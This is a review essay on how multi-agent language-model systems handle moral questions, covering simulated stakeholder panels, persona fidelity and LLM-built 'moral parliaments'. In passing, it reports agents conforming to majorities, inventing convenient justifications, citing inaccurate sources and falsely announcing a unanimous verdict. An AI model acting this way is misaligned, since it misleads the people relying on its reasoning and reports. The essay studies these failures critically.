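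Keeping to one ethical outlook is a stricter kind of stability. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three fairly small models four scenarios, such as lying to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in terms of duty, three in terms of outcomes and three in terms of character. They translated the answers into formal logic, with help from Google's Gemini, and looked for contradictions between answers to prompts of the same type.

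The reported contradiction rate of up to 78 per cent comes from seven of the nine pairs of answers about the dying mother when the dilemma was framed in terms of duty. Over the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, about 18 per cent. The prompts also differed in more than wording. One describes the lie as a breach of the duty to tell the truth, and another describes telling the truth as a failure to protect a vulnerable person. Someone who takes duty seriously could hesitate over both, because the two duties conflict. Most readers would not call the researchers' own example of an inconsistency a contradiction. In it, Llama makes the right choice depend on motives and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other.

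Both studies can show that a verdict is unreliable, but not that a steady one is right. A model that cleared the writer of every Reddit post would never change its verdict under any of these tests, and neither would a group that had settled on always saving humans.

### Whether the reasons are good

*Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that researchers should mostly stop evaluating models by whether their verdicts match a reference answer. The paper surveys 69 studies of moral competence in language models, of which 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, 28 checked consistency, 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and only 10 asked whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched.

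Their argument borrows from the philosopher John Rawls. Reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so there is no single answer for a survey to find. Researchers have to combine the responses, and different methods give different results. The combined judgments can even contradict each other. Suppose a committee agrees that the nurse should get the ventilator if and only if she will recover in time to work and usefulness is a fair ground for priority. One member accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each point, yet two of the three members would refuse her the ventilator.

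People in a society with many moral views do not expect one another to reach identical verdicts. They expect one another to be reasonable, so that they can predict and trust each other. Snoswell and colleagues name four marks of a reasonable agent, which apply to the ventilator case as follows:

- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range. Choosing the nurse or drawing lots would qualify, and selling the machine to the richer family would not.
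- It can justify them with adequate reasons.
- It is consistent across morally similar cases, so it would treat a paramedic much as it treats the nurse.
- Its mistakes are reasonable ones, such as misjudging her recovery time rather than forgetting that the other patient will die.

This suits moral disagreement much better than a distance from an average does. It also reveals inconsistencies that a count of verdicts misses. In the debate about the jaywalking children, Qwen3 argues in its first message that the car should not swerve, then votes for it to swerve. The MAD treats this as an ordinary vote for the children. In the next round, Qwen3 gives a sensible argument for the same vote, that children are less responsible for their actions, before it adopts the majority's verdict.

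Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable, adequate and similar, and nearly all the surveyed studies that scored reasoning relied on human raters. Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to split a justification into steps and compare each with what experts do. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, scoring whether a model identifies the relevant features, weighs them, attaches reasons to them, reaches a coherent judgment and notices missing information. Models generally beat non-experts on standard written cases, but the researchers warn that such cases make the test too easy because whoever wrote them has already picked out the details that matter. Most group experiments use similar cases, so their agents seldom have to pick out those details themselves.

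A good justification may also have little to do with the verdict. None of the 69 studies tested whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related "facsimile problem", in which a model can imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. In a group, agents that join the majority can also copy its best argument, so a judge reading the final messages would find the same good justification from five agents when only one had come up with it.

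Judges may also give higher marks to reasoning that supports the verdict they already favour. Researchers could check this by having each judge score equally careful arguments for the nurse and for the lottery, then asking which verdict the judge favours. If the scores follow the judges' own preferences, they again partly measure agreement with human verdicts, but from a much smaller sample of people than the Moral Machine had.

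## Simulated panels: agents standing in for stakeholder groups

A hospital board considering a ventilator rule usually needs to know how the rule will look to the people it affects, such as disabled patients, the nurses who must apply it and the lawyers who may have to defend it. Some researchers now simulate those people with a panel of agents, each instructed to speak for one group or outlook. Researchers who compared agents with the Moral Machine's participants were instead asking whether agents choose as people do on average.

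### How a panel is built

Building a panel means choosing whom to represent, writing a persona for each member, running the discussion and identifying the outcome. Zohny built a system called ADEPT to do this. His first ventilator panel had two stakeholders (a disability-rights advocate and an intensive-care nurse) and four personas with ethical outlooks.

ADEPT stores each persona in a file with eight fields, including a core principle, the questions the persona would ask, its criteria for deciding, its style of argument and its "forbidden moves". Zohny took the content from published philosophy, law, professional codes and stakeholder views. The nurse persona is therefore a summary of published views about nursing, which may differ from what nurses in a given hospital think.

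All six agents ran on OpenAI's o3 model. After their secret ballot, a neutral agent wrote a one-page summary. The ballot offered only four fixed rules, so it left out some of the agents' proposals, including the nurse's for a trial of five to seven days on the ventilator before any withdrawal, and the disability-rights advocate's for recalibrated survival scores and a lottery as the main method.

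### Two panels on the ventilators

Zohny ran a second panel on the same case. He replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal arbiter, and kept the other four personas. These are the votes:

| Persona | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess and withdraw | Lottery for ties |
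| Consequentialist (judges by outcomes) | Reassess and withdraw | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist (judges by good character) | Lottery for ties | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | Not a member |
| Care ethicist (judges by relationships) | Lottery for ties | Not a member |
| Deontologist | Not a member | No withdrawal |
| Legal arbiter | Not a member | Lottery for ties |

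Both panels voted 4–2 to rank patients by prognosis and use the weighted lottery only to break ties. Three of the four personas on both panels changed their votes, although Zohny's abstract gives the number as four.

The arguments changed too. The legal arbiter said that no English authority supports withdrawing treatment solely to give the machine to someone else, and Zohny thinks this probably swayed the nurse and the consequentialist. On Panel A, the consequentialist had estimated that reassessment and withdrawal would save six to nine more people than allocating once. On Panel B, it estimated the loss of survivors under the lottery rule at less than 2 per cent, and judged that public trust, fewer lawsuits and less trauma among staff outweighed that loss. If both estimates refer to the 58 patients in the case, they are hard to reconcile, since 2 per cent of 58 is about one person. The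 agent never explained how it had quantified trust, and Zohny calls its reasoning "adaptively convenient".

Several agents chose the lottery rule because they thought it avoided taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. But the rule does not mention withdrawal, while each of the other three rules either allows or forbids it. The agents seem to have assumed the reading they preferred. A human committee could have asked the board what the rule meant.

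Two runs can show that panels reach the same verdict through different arguments and coalitions, but not that the new members caused the difference, because Zohny ran each panel only once and the model's answers are partly random. If each continuing persona independently had a 50 per cent chance of changing its vote on a rerun with the same colleagues, three or more of the four would change in 31 per cent of reruns. If the chance were 10 per cent, this would happen in fewer than 0.5 per cent of reruns, and the new members would be a much better explanation. Running Panel A twenty times would show which rate is closer to the truth.

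The panels' agreement is just as hard to interpret. The lottery rule may be the most defensible of the four, or o3 may lean toward options that look moderate regardless of persona. Zohny raises the second possibility himself.

### A jury with a known ending

One way to judge a simulated discussion is to base it on a story with a known ending. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, used Sidney Lumet's 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury first votes 11–1 to convict a young man of murder and the lone dissenter gradually persuades the rest to acquit. Each of twelve agents received the evidence and a persona based on a different juror, including his job, temperament, prejudices, main arguments and opening vote.

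Ersoz ran two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, three times under each of three conditions. The program polled the jurors every twelve turns and declared a hung jury, one that cannot reach a unanimous verdict, after three polls in a row without a change. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. The table gives the average number of vote changes per run.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
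|---|---|---|
| Opening votes assigned, as in the film | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No opening votes assigned | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Votes assigned, plus an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The only verdict was an acquittal by Llama agents with no assigned votes. Ersoz concludes that how closely a model resembles human deliberation depends on its flexibility, not its capability. He attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's ratings of its answers. He acknowledges that OpenAI has not published the details of that training. The two models also differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause.

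The measure of flexibility is also weak. It counts every vote change, whatever the direction or reason, so an agent that changed its vote at random would look flexible. The three Llama runs with the open-minded instruction had 5, 5 and 8 vote changes, and all three juries hung. Some Llama agents falsely announced that the jury was unanimous, added stage directions and wrote "THE END", which suggests they were writing a film scene as much as weighing evidence.

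Even the acquittal did not repeat the film's plot. It took six vote changes, and every juror who started on guilty had to change at least once, so at least half the jury already favoured acquittal when the counting began.

The film is a questionable standard because a screenwriter decided how it ends. Ersoz had no human jury for comparison, and twelve real people given the same file might also have deadlocked or convicted. Some of the agents' rigidity also came from their instructions. The persona for the angriest juror describes him as absolutely certain of the defendant's guilt, so an agent that played him faithfully should be hard to move. The same difficulty arises on any panel. If the agent playing a disability-rights advocate never gives way, it may be representing a firm commitment accurately or ignoring what the others have written.

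### Who comes to the meeting

Studies of local government have found that people who attend public meetings tend to be older, richer and more likely to own a car than the population as a whole. When the transport agency for greater Boston redesigned its bus network, it held online hearings where elected officials spoke first and residents then had a few minutes each. Most of those residents wanted to keep their own route.

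In *AGORA*, Cho and Wu (2026) used agents to estimate how much the mix of people at a meeting matters. They created 64 personas with different incomes, ages, disabilities and ways of travelling, and drew eight for each meeting. The eight kinds of meeting included a representative one and others dominated by affluent older residents, car owners or people who depend on buses. A planning agent proposed bus routes, a program calculated their costs and coverage, and the personas criticised the plan and voted on it. The planning agent then revised it, for up to eight rounds. In half of the runs, a plan also had to meet minimum standards for support, service and fairness between groups.

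The researchers ran each kind of meeting ten times on two standard test networks, one with 15 stops and one with 30. Who attended made no significant difference to the costs or coverage of the final plans on either network. With gates on the smaller network, the typical passenger cost ranged only from 16.7 to 17.2 across the eight kinds of meeting.

Cho and Wu suggest that a well-structured process can offset much of the bias in who attends. Another explanation is that all 64 personas ran on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which may judge bus routes similarly whichever persona it is given. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it included no real meetings for comparison.

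They also argue that attendance affects the plan through discussion, because without discussion every kind of meeting produced the same plan. But in that condition a formula used the members' average preferences to pick one ready-made plan from a short published list, so the plans had little room to differ. The variation that appeared with discussion may be mostly random differences between runs.

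Discussion did not clearly improve the plans either. On the smaller network, it more than halved the operator's costs but raised the cost to passengers and cut the share of trips that needed no transfer from 99 per cent to between 77 and 80 per cent. A conventional algorithm with no agents did better than the typical plan produced by discussion on all three measures.

Cho and Wu describe their aim as "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism" and say they do not want to replace public hearings. But they also recommend representative simulated populations as a safeguard when an agency cannot guarantee balanced attendance. That advice depends on the realism they say they are not aiming for, and the advantage of representative meetings in their data was not statistically significant.

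### Whether the stand-ins are faithful

An agent can represent a group only if it stays in character. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) tested this in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They assigned agents nationalities and put them in groups of five to discuss survey questions about international affairs, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. The researchers kept only agents whose first answers fitted the survey results for their country, so every agent began in character.

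In debates, an agent that was alone against four others changed its answer in 46 per cent of cases, and 88 per cent of those changes were to the group's answer. Most students in Asch's experiments resisted the majority when they had a single ally, but agents in a minority of two still changed their answers in 44 per cent of cases. Some of these changes are noise, since 15 per cent of agents in groups that had been unanimous from the start also changed their answers.

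Baltaji and colleagues also report two rarer and stranger failures. They call it confabulation when an agent's final answer matches neither its first answer nor anything said in the discussion. This happened in 1.6 per cent of cases when agents were told to collaborate and 1.1 per cent when they were told to debate. They call it impersonation when an agent takes on another nationality, as when the Spanish agent in the discussion about Ukraine began a message "As the French agent". This happened about once in 200 messages during collaboration. The researchers give two different figures for debates, 0.018 per cent and one in 2,000, both far lower. These rates contradict their abstract, which states that instructions to debate made agents less consistent.

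Newer personas still have trouble staying consistent. *PICon* (2026) uses a series of linked questions to check whether a persona contradicts itself, contradicts known facts or changes its answer when asked again. The researchers compared eight persona agents with 63 people, and no agent did well on all three checks.

An agent can also converse well without behaving like the people it represents. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) ran games in which six people, six agents or three of each tried to reach a consensus. The agents kept to the topic better than the people did and made everyone more productive, but their behavior was distinctly different from the people's.

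In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of human and simulated groups. They recruited 2,832 people living in the United States to discuss statements such as "Euthanasia can be justified" in groups of four, and kept the 697 groups (2,788 people) that finished every stage with usable answers. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) before and after three rounds of discussion. In each round, everyone wrote a short public post and chatted with a different member of the group. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each participant, an agent that received the person's demographic details, opening rating, reasons and first post, and had the twins hold the same discussion.

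To measure convergence, Chuang and colleagues compared the standard deviation of a group's ratings before and after. A group that starts at 1, 2, 5 and 6 loses about 0.3 if the member at 1 moves to 2. These are the average changes for people and for twins running on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Public posts | Private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Twins | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Twins after fine-tuning | −0.11 | −0.06 |

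The twins' private opinions converged more than three times as much as people's. The gap in public posts is less certain because it is smaller than the reported margins of error. The twins moved toward their partners' opinions as people do, but too readily. One participant firmly denied that the mainstream news media do a good job and still called them very biased in the last round. That participant's twin announced a "change of heart" and finished at 6.

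Fine-tuning the twins on what participants in other groups had written made them resemble people much more closely, including on topics they had not trained on. But this requires hundreds of real discussions, and most panel designers don't have even the opening opinions that the ordinary twins received.

Simulated groups can therefore fail in opposite directions. Ersoz's jurors hardly changed their positions and the twins changed theirs too much, so a designer cannot assume that panels always exaggerate agreement or always exaggerate conflict. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, since the jurors had to play fixed characters and most had an assigned vote.

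The content of the persona also matters. *Wiki-Talkie* (Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) collected real discussions between Wikipedia editors in five languages and had four models write an editor's next comment. In some runs the model received a profile of the editor, with details such as gender, profession and interests. In others it received 5 to 20 of the editor's past comments, or a description of how the editor behaves in discussions. The researchers classified each comment by what it did, such as criticising, asking for a change or reporting one, and measured how far the agents' mix of comment types was from the editors', with 0 meaning a perfect match.

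Past comments worked best, with the closest match at 0.085 for one model in English (lower is closer). The profile improved the match for only one of the four models, and only from 0.150 to 0.147 averaged over the languages. It also generally made the text less like the editor's actual writing than using no persona did. Panels mostly rely on descriptions like this profile, so a label such as "low-income bus user" may add little to what the model would write anyway.

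With every kind of persona, the agents wrote fewer negative comments than people and avoided extremes of tone. On a panel, an agent playing an angry resident would therefore probably be politer than the resident. The test covered only single replies to real people, so it cannot show how far the agents would drift over a whole discussion among themselves.

### Panels in place of consultation

The case for simulated panels is strongest when the aim is to find arguments, because an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. If an agent playing a lawyer says that no English legal authority supports taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another, the hospital can ask a real lawyer to check. Panels also cost little and are easy to rerun with different members. Zohny suggests using them to teach ethics and to find objections to a policy before it is adopted.

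Claims made by a simulated panel need to be checked. Zohny's simulated care ethicist supported its claims about moral distress and public confidence with two inaccurate citations. A panel also cannot report facts that nobody has written down, such as that a reassessment form takes the nurses on one ward an hour to complete. Consulting real stakeholders is often the only way to learn such facts.

Critics also object that a panel speaking for people can reduce a group to a stereotype. On both of Zohny's panels, a single agent argued for all disabled people, although disabled people disagree with one another about how to ration treatment. Zohny admits that his personas are stylised and argue more neatly than real people do. A designer could include several personas from the same group with conflicting views, or build each one from a real person's past comments. Using real comments would make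 the personas more faithful, but the people who wrote them never agreed to let an agent speak for them. Fucci and colleagues measured how well agents matched the editors as a population, partly because a faithful imitation of one person raises the same worry about impersonation and consent.

Simulated panels can also create false consent. Suppose the health region announced that a disability-rights advocate had supported its ventilator rule. An agent with that title did so on both of Zohny's panels, but no disabled person agreed to anything. Consultation lets people refuse, bargain and later hold the board to its promises, and an agent's vote does none of this for them. Zohny wants his panels' output to prompt human reflection, not replace human judgment. That is a good answer for a researcher, but an agency short of money could still treat the cheap panel as enough consultation.

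Defenders can reply that real consultation often falls short too, as the hearings in Boston did, and that a simulated panel might at least include the people who stay at home. But anyone can count who attended a hearing and invite those who were missing, while a bias inside the model is much harder to detect. The groups least likely to attend may also have written less of the text that the model learned from.

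The third concern is that whoever picks the members can pick the outcome, which Zohny calls selection bias. Being able to rerun a panel makes this worse. If a policy would win on 30 per cent of runs, someone who ran the panel five times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one approval to publish (1 − 0.7⁵). Reruns can also help address the problem if the designer fixes the members and the number of runs in advance, varies the membership as Cho and Wu did, and publishes every result. Even then, the designer writes the personas and the list of options.

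These concerns apply less to personas that represent an ethical theory, such as the deontologist, because a theory has no members whose consent an agent could fake. But the designer can still misstate the theory, and someone must still decide how many votes it gets.

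## The moral parliament: from philosophical proposal to agents representing ethical theories

In 2009, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right to decide what to do. They imagined a parliament of delegates representing the theories, in which a theory gets more votes the more likely the person thinks it is to be true. Researchers have since tried to build such parliaments out of language models.

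### Not knowing which theory is right

Philosophers call this problem moral uncertainty. A doctor could know every fact about the ventilator case, including how long the nurse will take to recover, and still not know whether to save the most lives or to give equal patients an equal chance. Her credence in a theory is the probability she gives that it is true.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses a smaller case. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of animals such as pigs also matters but that of clams is negligible, 10 per cent that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong.

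One simple method is to follow the most likely theory. Under this method, Kira would eat the pork pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. The result also depends on how finely one divides the theories. Someone might have 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in egoism. If they split the 90 per cent evenly among ten versions of utilitarianism, each version has only 9 per cent, and they would have to act as an egoist.

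Kira could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50 per cent. But this method doesn't account for how much is at stake under each theory. Under the theory that counts only human welfare, the choice is about how much Kira enjoys one meal, while under others it is about killing an animal or breaking an absolute rule.

The best-known way to include stakes is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Each theory scores every option by how worth choosing it is. Kira multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds up the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total. Newberry and Ord think she would probably choose the lentils. But the method needs all the scores to be on one scale, and a very unlikely theory can determine the choice. They offer the parliament as a way to avoid both problems.

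### Delegates who expect a lottery

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints Bostrom's 2009 summary of the model. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the credence you give it. The delegates bargain over issues and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Delegates of a minor theory can get their way on an issue they consider very important by giving up influence elsewhere. Bostrom's example is a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism, who might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

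If the option with the most votes won, delegates with a majority would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. Delegates with 60 per cent of the votes would then expect to lose 40 per cent of the time, so they have a reason to look for an option that everyone finds nearly as good as their favourite. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids the risk of acting on an option that hardly anyone supports. Real delegates would soon discover this, so the deception depends on the delegates being imaginary.

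Here is an invented example with three theories and three options. Each theory scores the options from 0 to 10.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score for A | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Score for B | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Score for C | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected score if all vote for their favourite | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.65 |

If the delegates don't bargain and the option with the most votes wins, A wins with 45 per cent. Following the most likely theory also picks A. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness picks B, whose total is 0.45 × 8 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.20 × 10 = 8.05, against 4.9 for A and 4.5 for C.

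The bottom row shows what the delegates expect from the lottery if they make no deal. Theory 1's delegates expect 0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 8 = 6.1. If everyone agrees to vote for B, the three theories get 8, 7 and 10, which is more than each expects from the lottery. B then receives every vote, so the real rule and the imagined one give the same answer.

The deal works only if delegates keep their promises. Once everyone else has agreed to vote for B, theory 1's delegates can raise their expected score from 8 to 8.9 by secretly voting for A. Theory 2's delegates can likewise raise theirs from 7 to 8.05 by voting for C. If both groups cheat, their scores fall back to 6.1 and 4.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. The LessWrong post lists this as an open question, along with blackmail. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail but admitted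 that he had no full specification of what delegates may do and no rule for setting the agenda.

### Which steps need a common scale

Suppose theory 2 scored the options out of 100 instead of 10, giving them 0, 70 and 100. Their relative scores under that theory would be the same, but C's expected choiceworthiness would rise to 36 and B's to only 30.1, so C would now win. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness therefore requires knowing how many points on one theory's scale equal a point on another's. There is no agreed way to convert between the scales of a theory that forbids pork absolutely and one that weighs pleasures.

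Each theory's delegates compare only their own scores, so bargaining does not need a common scale. On the new scale, theory 2's delegates would compare 70 for B with 49 for the lottery and would still accept the deal.

But those scores have to express more than a ranking. Theory 2's delegates will accept B only if they score it above about 4.4, on a scale where A is 0 and C is 10, because below that the lottery is better for them. Delegates of a theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden could not tell whether to accept B, because their theory gives them no such score.

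The same check raises doubts about Newberry and Ord's example. They think Kira's parliament would most plausibly choose the lentils, because no delegate strongly objects to them. But the 40 delegates for human welfare rank lentils last, so they would prefer any lottery that might produce another dish. These delegates would agree to lentils only in return for a concession on another decision. If dinner is the only item on the agenda, the linguine looks like a better compromise. Half the delegates consider it permissible, another 40 rank it second, and only the 10 who count clams' welfare strongly object.

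The LessWrong commenters suggested replacing the vote with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that chooses the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. In the example, B's product is 1.9 × 2.1 × 5.35, and neither A nor C improves on the lottery for everyone. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, claims that this formula also needs a common scale because it multiplies gains from different theories. That seems mistaken, because scoring theory 2 out of 100 instead of 10 would multiply every option's product by ten and leave the winner unchanged.

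### Fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

Philosophers call a method fanatical if a theory with very low credence can control the decision by assigning enormous stakes to it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The right room contains a collapsed person, and the left room has four registered residents, with a 50 per cent chance that they are still inside. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks the left room slightly higher, and 0.01 in a deontological theory that requires it to save the person it can see.

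| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against the theory it considers 99 per cent likely. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the highest degree their definition allows. Of the alternatives they propose, a trimmed mean reduces the problem, and ranking actions by their credence-weighted median score removes it. But with only two theories, the median is always the score given by the likelier one, so this method amounts to following your favourite theory.

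In a hundred-member parliament, the deontological theory would get one delegate and the robot would go left. A theory's delegates can use their influence on the decisions they care about most, but they cannot gain more influence by claiming that every decision is vital.

A commenter on the LessWrong post illustrates a drawback of this protection with a single decision in which one theory considers A vastly worse than B, while a slightly more likely theory considers A slightly better. The more likely theory's delegates have no reason to give way, so the parliament chooses A. Other commenters suggested having the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up, so they could promise to yield on small matters in return for support on large ones.

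The parliament's preferences can also form a cycle. If three theories have equal credence and rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A person who faced these choices one at a time could make a series of decisions that every theory considers worse than another available series. Settling all of life's decisions in one session would remove the problem, but nobody could work out what such a session would decide. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that seems to make some problem of this kind unavoidable. He showed that any method is either reckless about tiny probabilities of huge stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices.

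### Language models as delegates

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a parliament whose delegates are language models. Each delegate stands for one theory, such as deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, and consists of three models. A generator writes answers, a modifier edits other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the theory. The procedure, which they call Simultaneous Modification, has five steps:

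1. Every generator answers the question from its theory's point of view.
2. Each modifier edits the answer of the delegate before it in a circle, to bring it closer to its own theory.
3. The answers move on around the circle until every modifier has edited every answer except the one its own delegate wrote. With three delegates, this takes two rounds.
4. Every evaluator scores every finished answer.
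5. The program multiplies each score by the credence in that evaluator's theory and adds them up. The answer with the highest total wins.

In one example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontological generator proposes equal shares. The utilitarian modifier makes the shares "proportional to their stated caloric needs", and the virtue-ethics modifier adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The resulting policy is reasonable, but the first edit removed equal shares, and the deontological delegate got nothing in return.

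The paper describes delegates who believe that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome, but the procedure contains no vote, lottery or bargaining. Step 5 maximizes expected choiceworthiness, with each theory's scores limited to the range from 0 to 1. This limit controls fanaticism, because a theory with 0.01 credence can add at most 0.01 to an answer's total. It also stipulates how the theories' scales compare, so a theory on which the choice barely matters can use the full range, just like one on which lives are at stake.

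Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers and three human scores for each answer, one per theory, and asked them to score 20 more. For comparison, the chatbots also gave a single score for all three theories. Separate scores reduced the sum of squared errors by 35.2, 72.3 and 64.3 per cent, an average of 57.3 per cent.

Much of this improvement came from the design of the test. In one item, the question is whether a harmless lie is acceptable and the answer is no. Humans scored that answer 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. A chatbot that can give only one score for all three theories does best with 0.63, which is still far from the first two. The paper's abstract also describes the comparison as "zero-shot" (without examples), so some of the gain probably came from the 40 scored examples.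 Even with them, the evaluators' typical error was between 0.22 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The modifiers, which would make the compromises, remain untested. The proposed training rewards a modifier for fitting its own theory, raising the answer's total score, and producing the top answer in a round. It gets the last reward only if its own evaluator scores the answer highly enough. Ouwerx and colleagues included this condition because they feared that a modifier would become a "people pleaser". They also worried that a deontological modifier might recommend killing one person to save five because the other evaluators would like it.

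### A parliament without language models

Rethink Priorities released its Moral Parliament Tool in 2024 to help donors divide money among charitable projects. It works by formula and contains no language models. Each delegate holds a worldview, described by the weight it gives to different beneficiaries, to present and future people, to preventing harm versus creating benefits, to pleasure or justice, and to risk. Each of 19 invented projects has ratings for the same features and for the size of its effects. The tool combines these weights and ratings to score every project under every worldview.

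The user then picks a method for turning scores into a budget. Rethink Priorities filled a parliament using a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and got very different budgets from the same delegates depending on the method. Following the most likely worldview favoured projects against global catastrophes. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness put the money into shrimp welfare and AI projects. Approval voting and Nash bargaining spread it widely. Even someone confident about their credences would therefore need a further reason to choose one method over another.

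The tool's bargaining is closer to the original idea than anything yet built with language models, because delegates accept a deal only if it leaves them better off than spending their own share of the budget. Rethink Priorities reports that such deals happen "somewhat rarely". As a rule of thumb, two delegates will compromise on a project only if each rates it at least half as good as its favourite. If deals between ethical theories are this rare, agents that represent those theories and reach agreement on nearly every question are probably not bargaining.

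### Theories in a hospital negotiation

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents negotiate over a hospital's scarce resources. In a typical case, eight patients needed different combinations of three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, two medicines, nursing hours and surgical slots. The program retrieved texts on an ethical framework and added them to one agent's prompt. The other agent had either no framework or instructions to discriminate by age, race, gender, wealth or citizenship. The two exchanged proposals for three rounds. The study ran 600 negotiations on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, covering 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of opponent.

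For each framework, the researchers chose a measure of how well an allocation served it. If the texts had shaped the agents' goals, an agent with a framework should do best on that framework's measure. The table shows scores for agents with five of the frameworks, each facing an opponent with no framework.

| Framework | Expected survival (utilitarian measure, higher is better) | Inequality (egalitarian measure, lower is better) | Needs met for the worst-off patient (Rawlsian measure, higher is better) |
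|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 0.268 | 0.504 |
| Egalitarian | 5.107 | 0.264 | 0.673 |
| Rawlsian (put the worst off first) | 4.938 | 0.302 | 0.668 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight to the disadvantaged) | 5.541 | 0.227 | 0.743 |
| Care ethics | 5.395 | 0.131 | 0.703 |

The matching agent did not come first on any of the three. The Rawlsian agent came fourth out of five on its own measure. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models lean toward prioritarian views whatever the prompt contains. The measures may also contribute, because they count a patient's need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource. A patient who needs forty hours of nursing and gets one hour counts as fully nursed, so an agent that spreads medicine and nursing thinly will do well on several measures at once. The prioritarian and care-ethics texts may have encouraged agents to spread resources this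 way.

They also conclude that the two agents together reached fair allocations that neither would have reached alone, but their main results do not show this. Each agent submitted its own final allocation, and the table scores the two separately and gives no first-round scores for comparison. When a Rawlsian agent faced the discriminating one, the worst-off patient's score was 0.593 in the Rawlsian agent's allocation and 0.061 in its opponent's. If the two agents had agreed, these scores would have been much closer.

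The title refers to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The circular choices above are a simple example of this difficulty. But the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, and it does not explain why a particular negotiation failed. The experiment was also not a parliament, because agents for rival theories never faced each other and nobody assigned credences to the theories.

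### Combining values without discussion

A system can also skip the discussion. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, fine-tuned five copies of a 12-billion-parameter model on answers that people had labelled with one of five values: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. These values come from a psychological account of people's moral intuitions, so they are not ethical theories about what people should do.

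All five agents answer a question, and another model splits their answers into short moral claims. The program forms every pair of claims, and a classifier rates each pair on the five values. The program then combines the ratings in many ways, some by score and some by rank, giving more weight to ratings that differ most from the others. After up to six layers of this, a model turns the top pair into a reply.

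The researchers used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare the replies with answers people had written for the same 11,375 prompts. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

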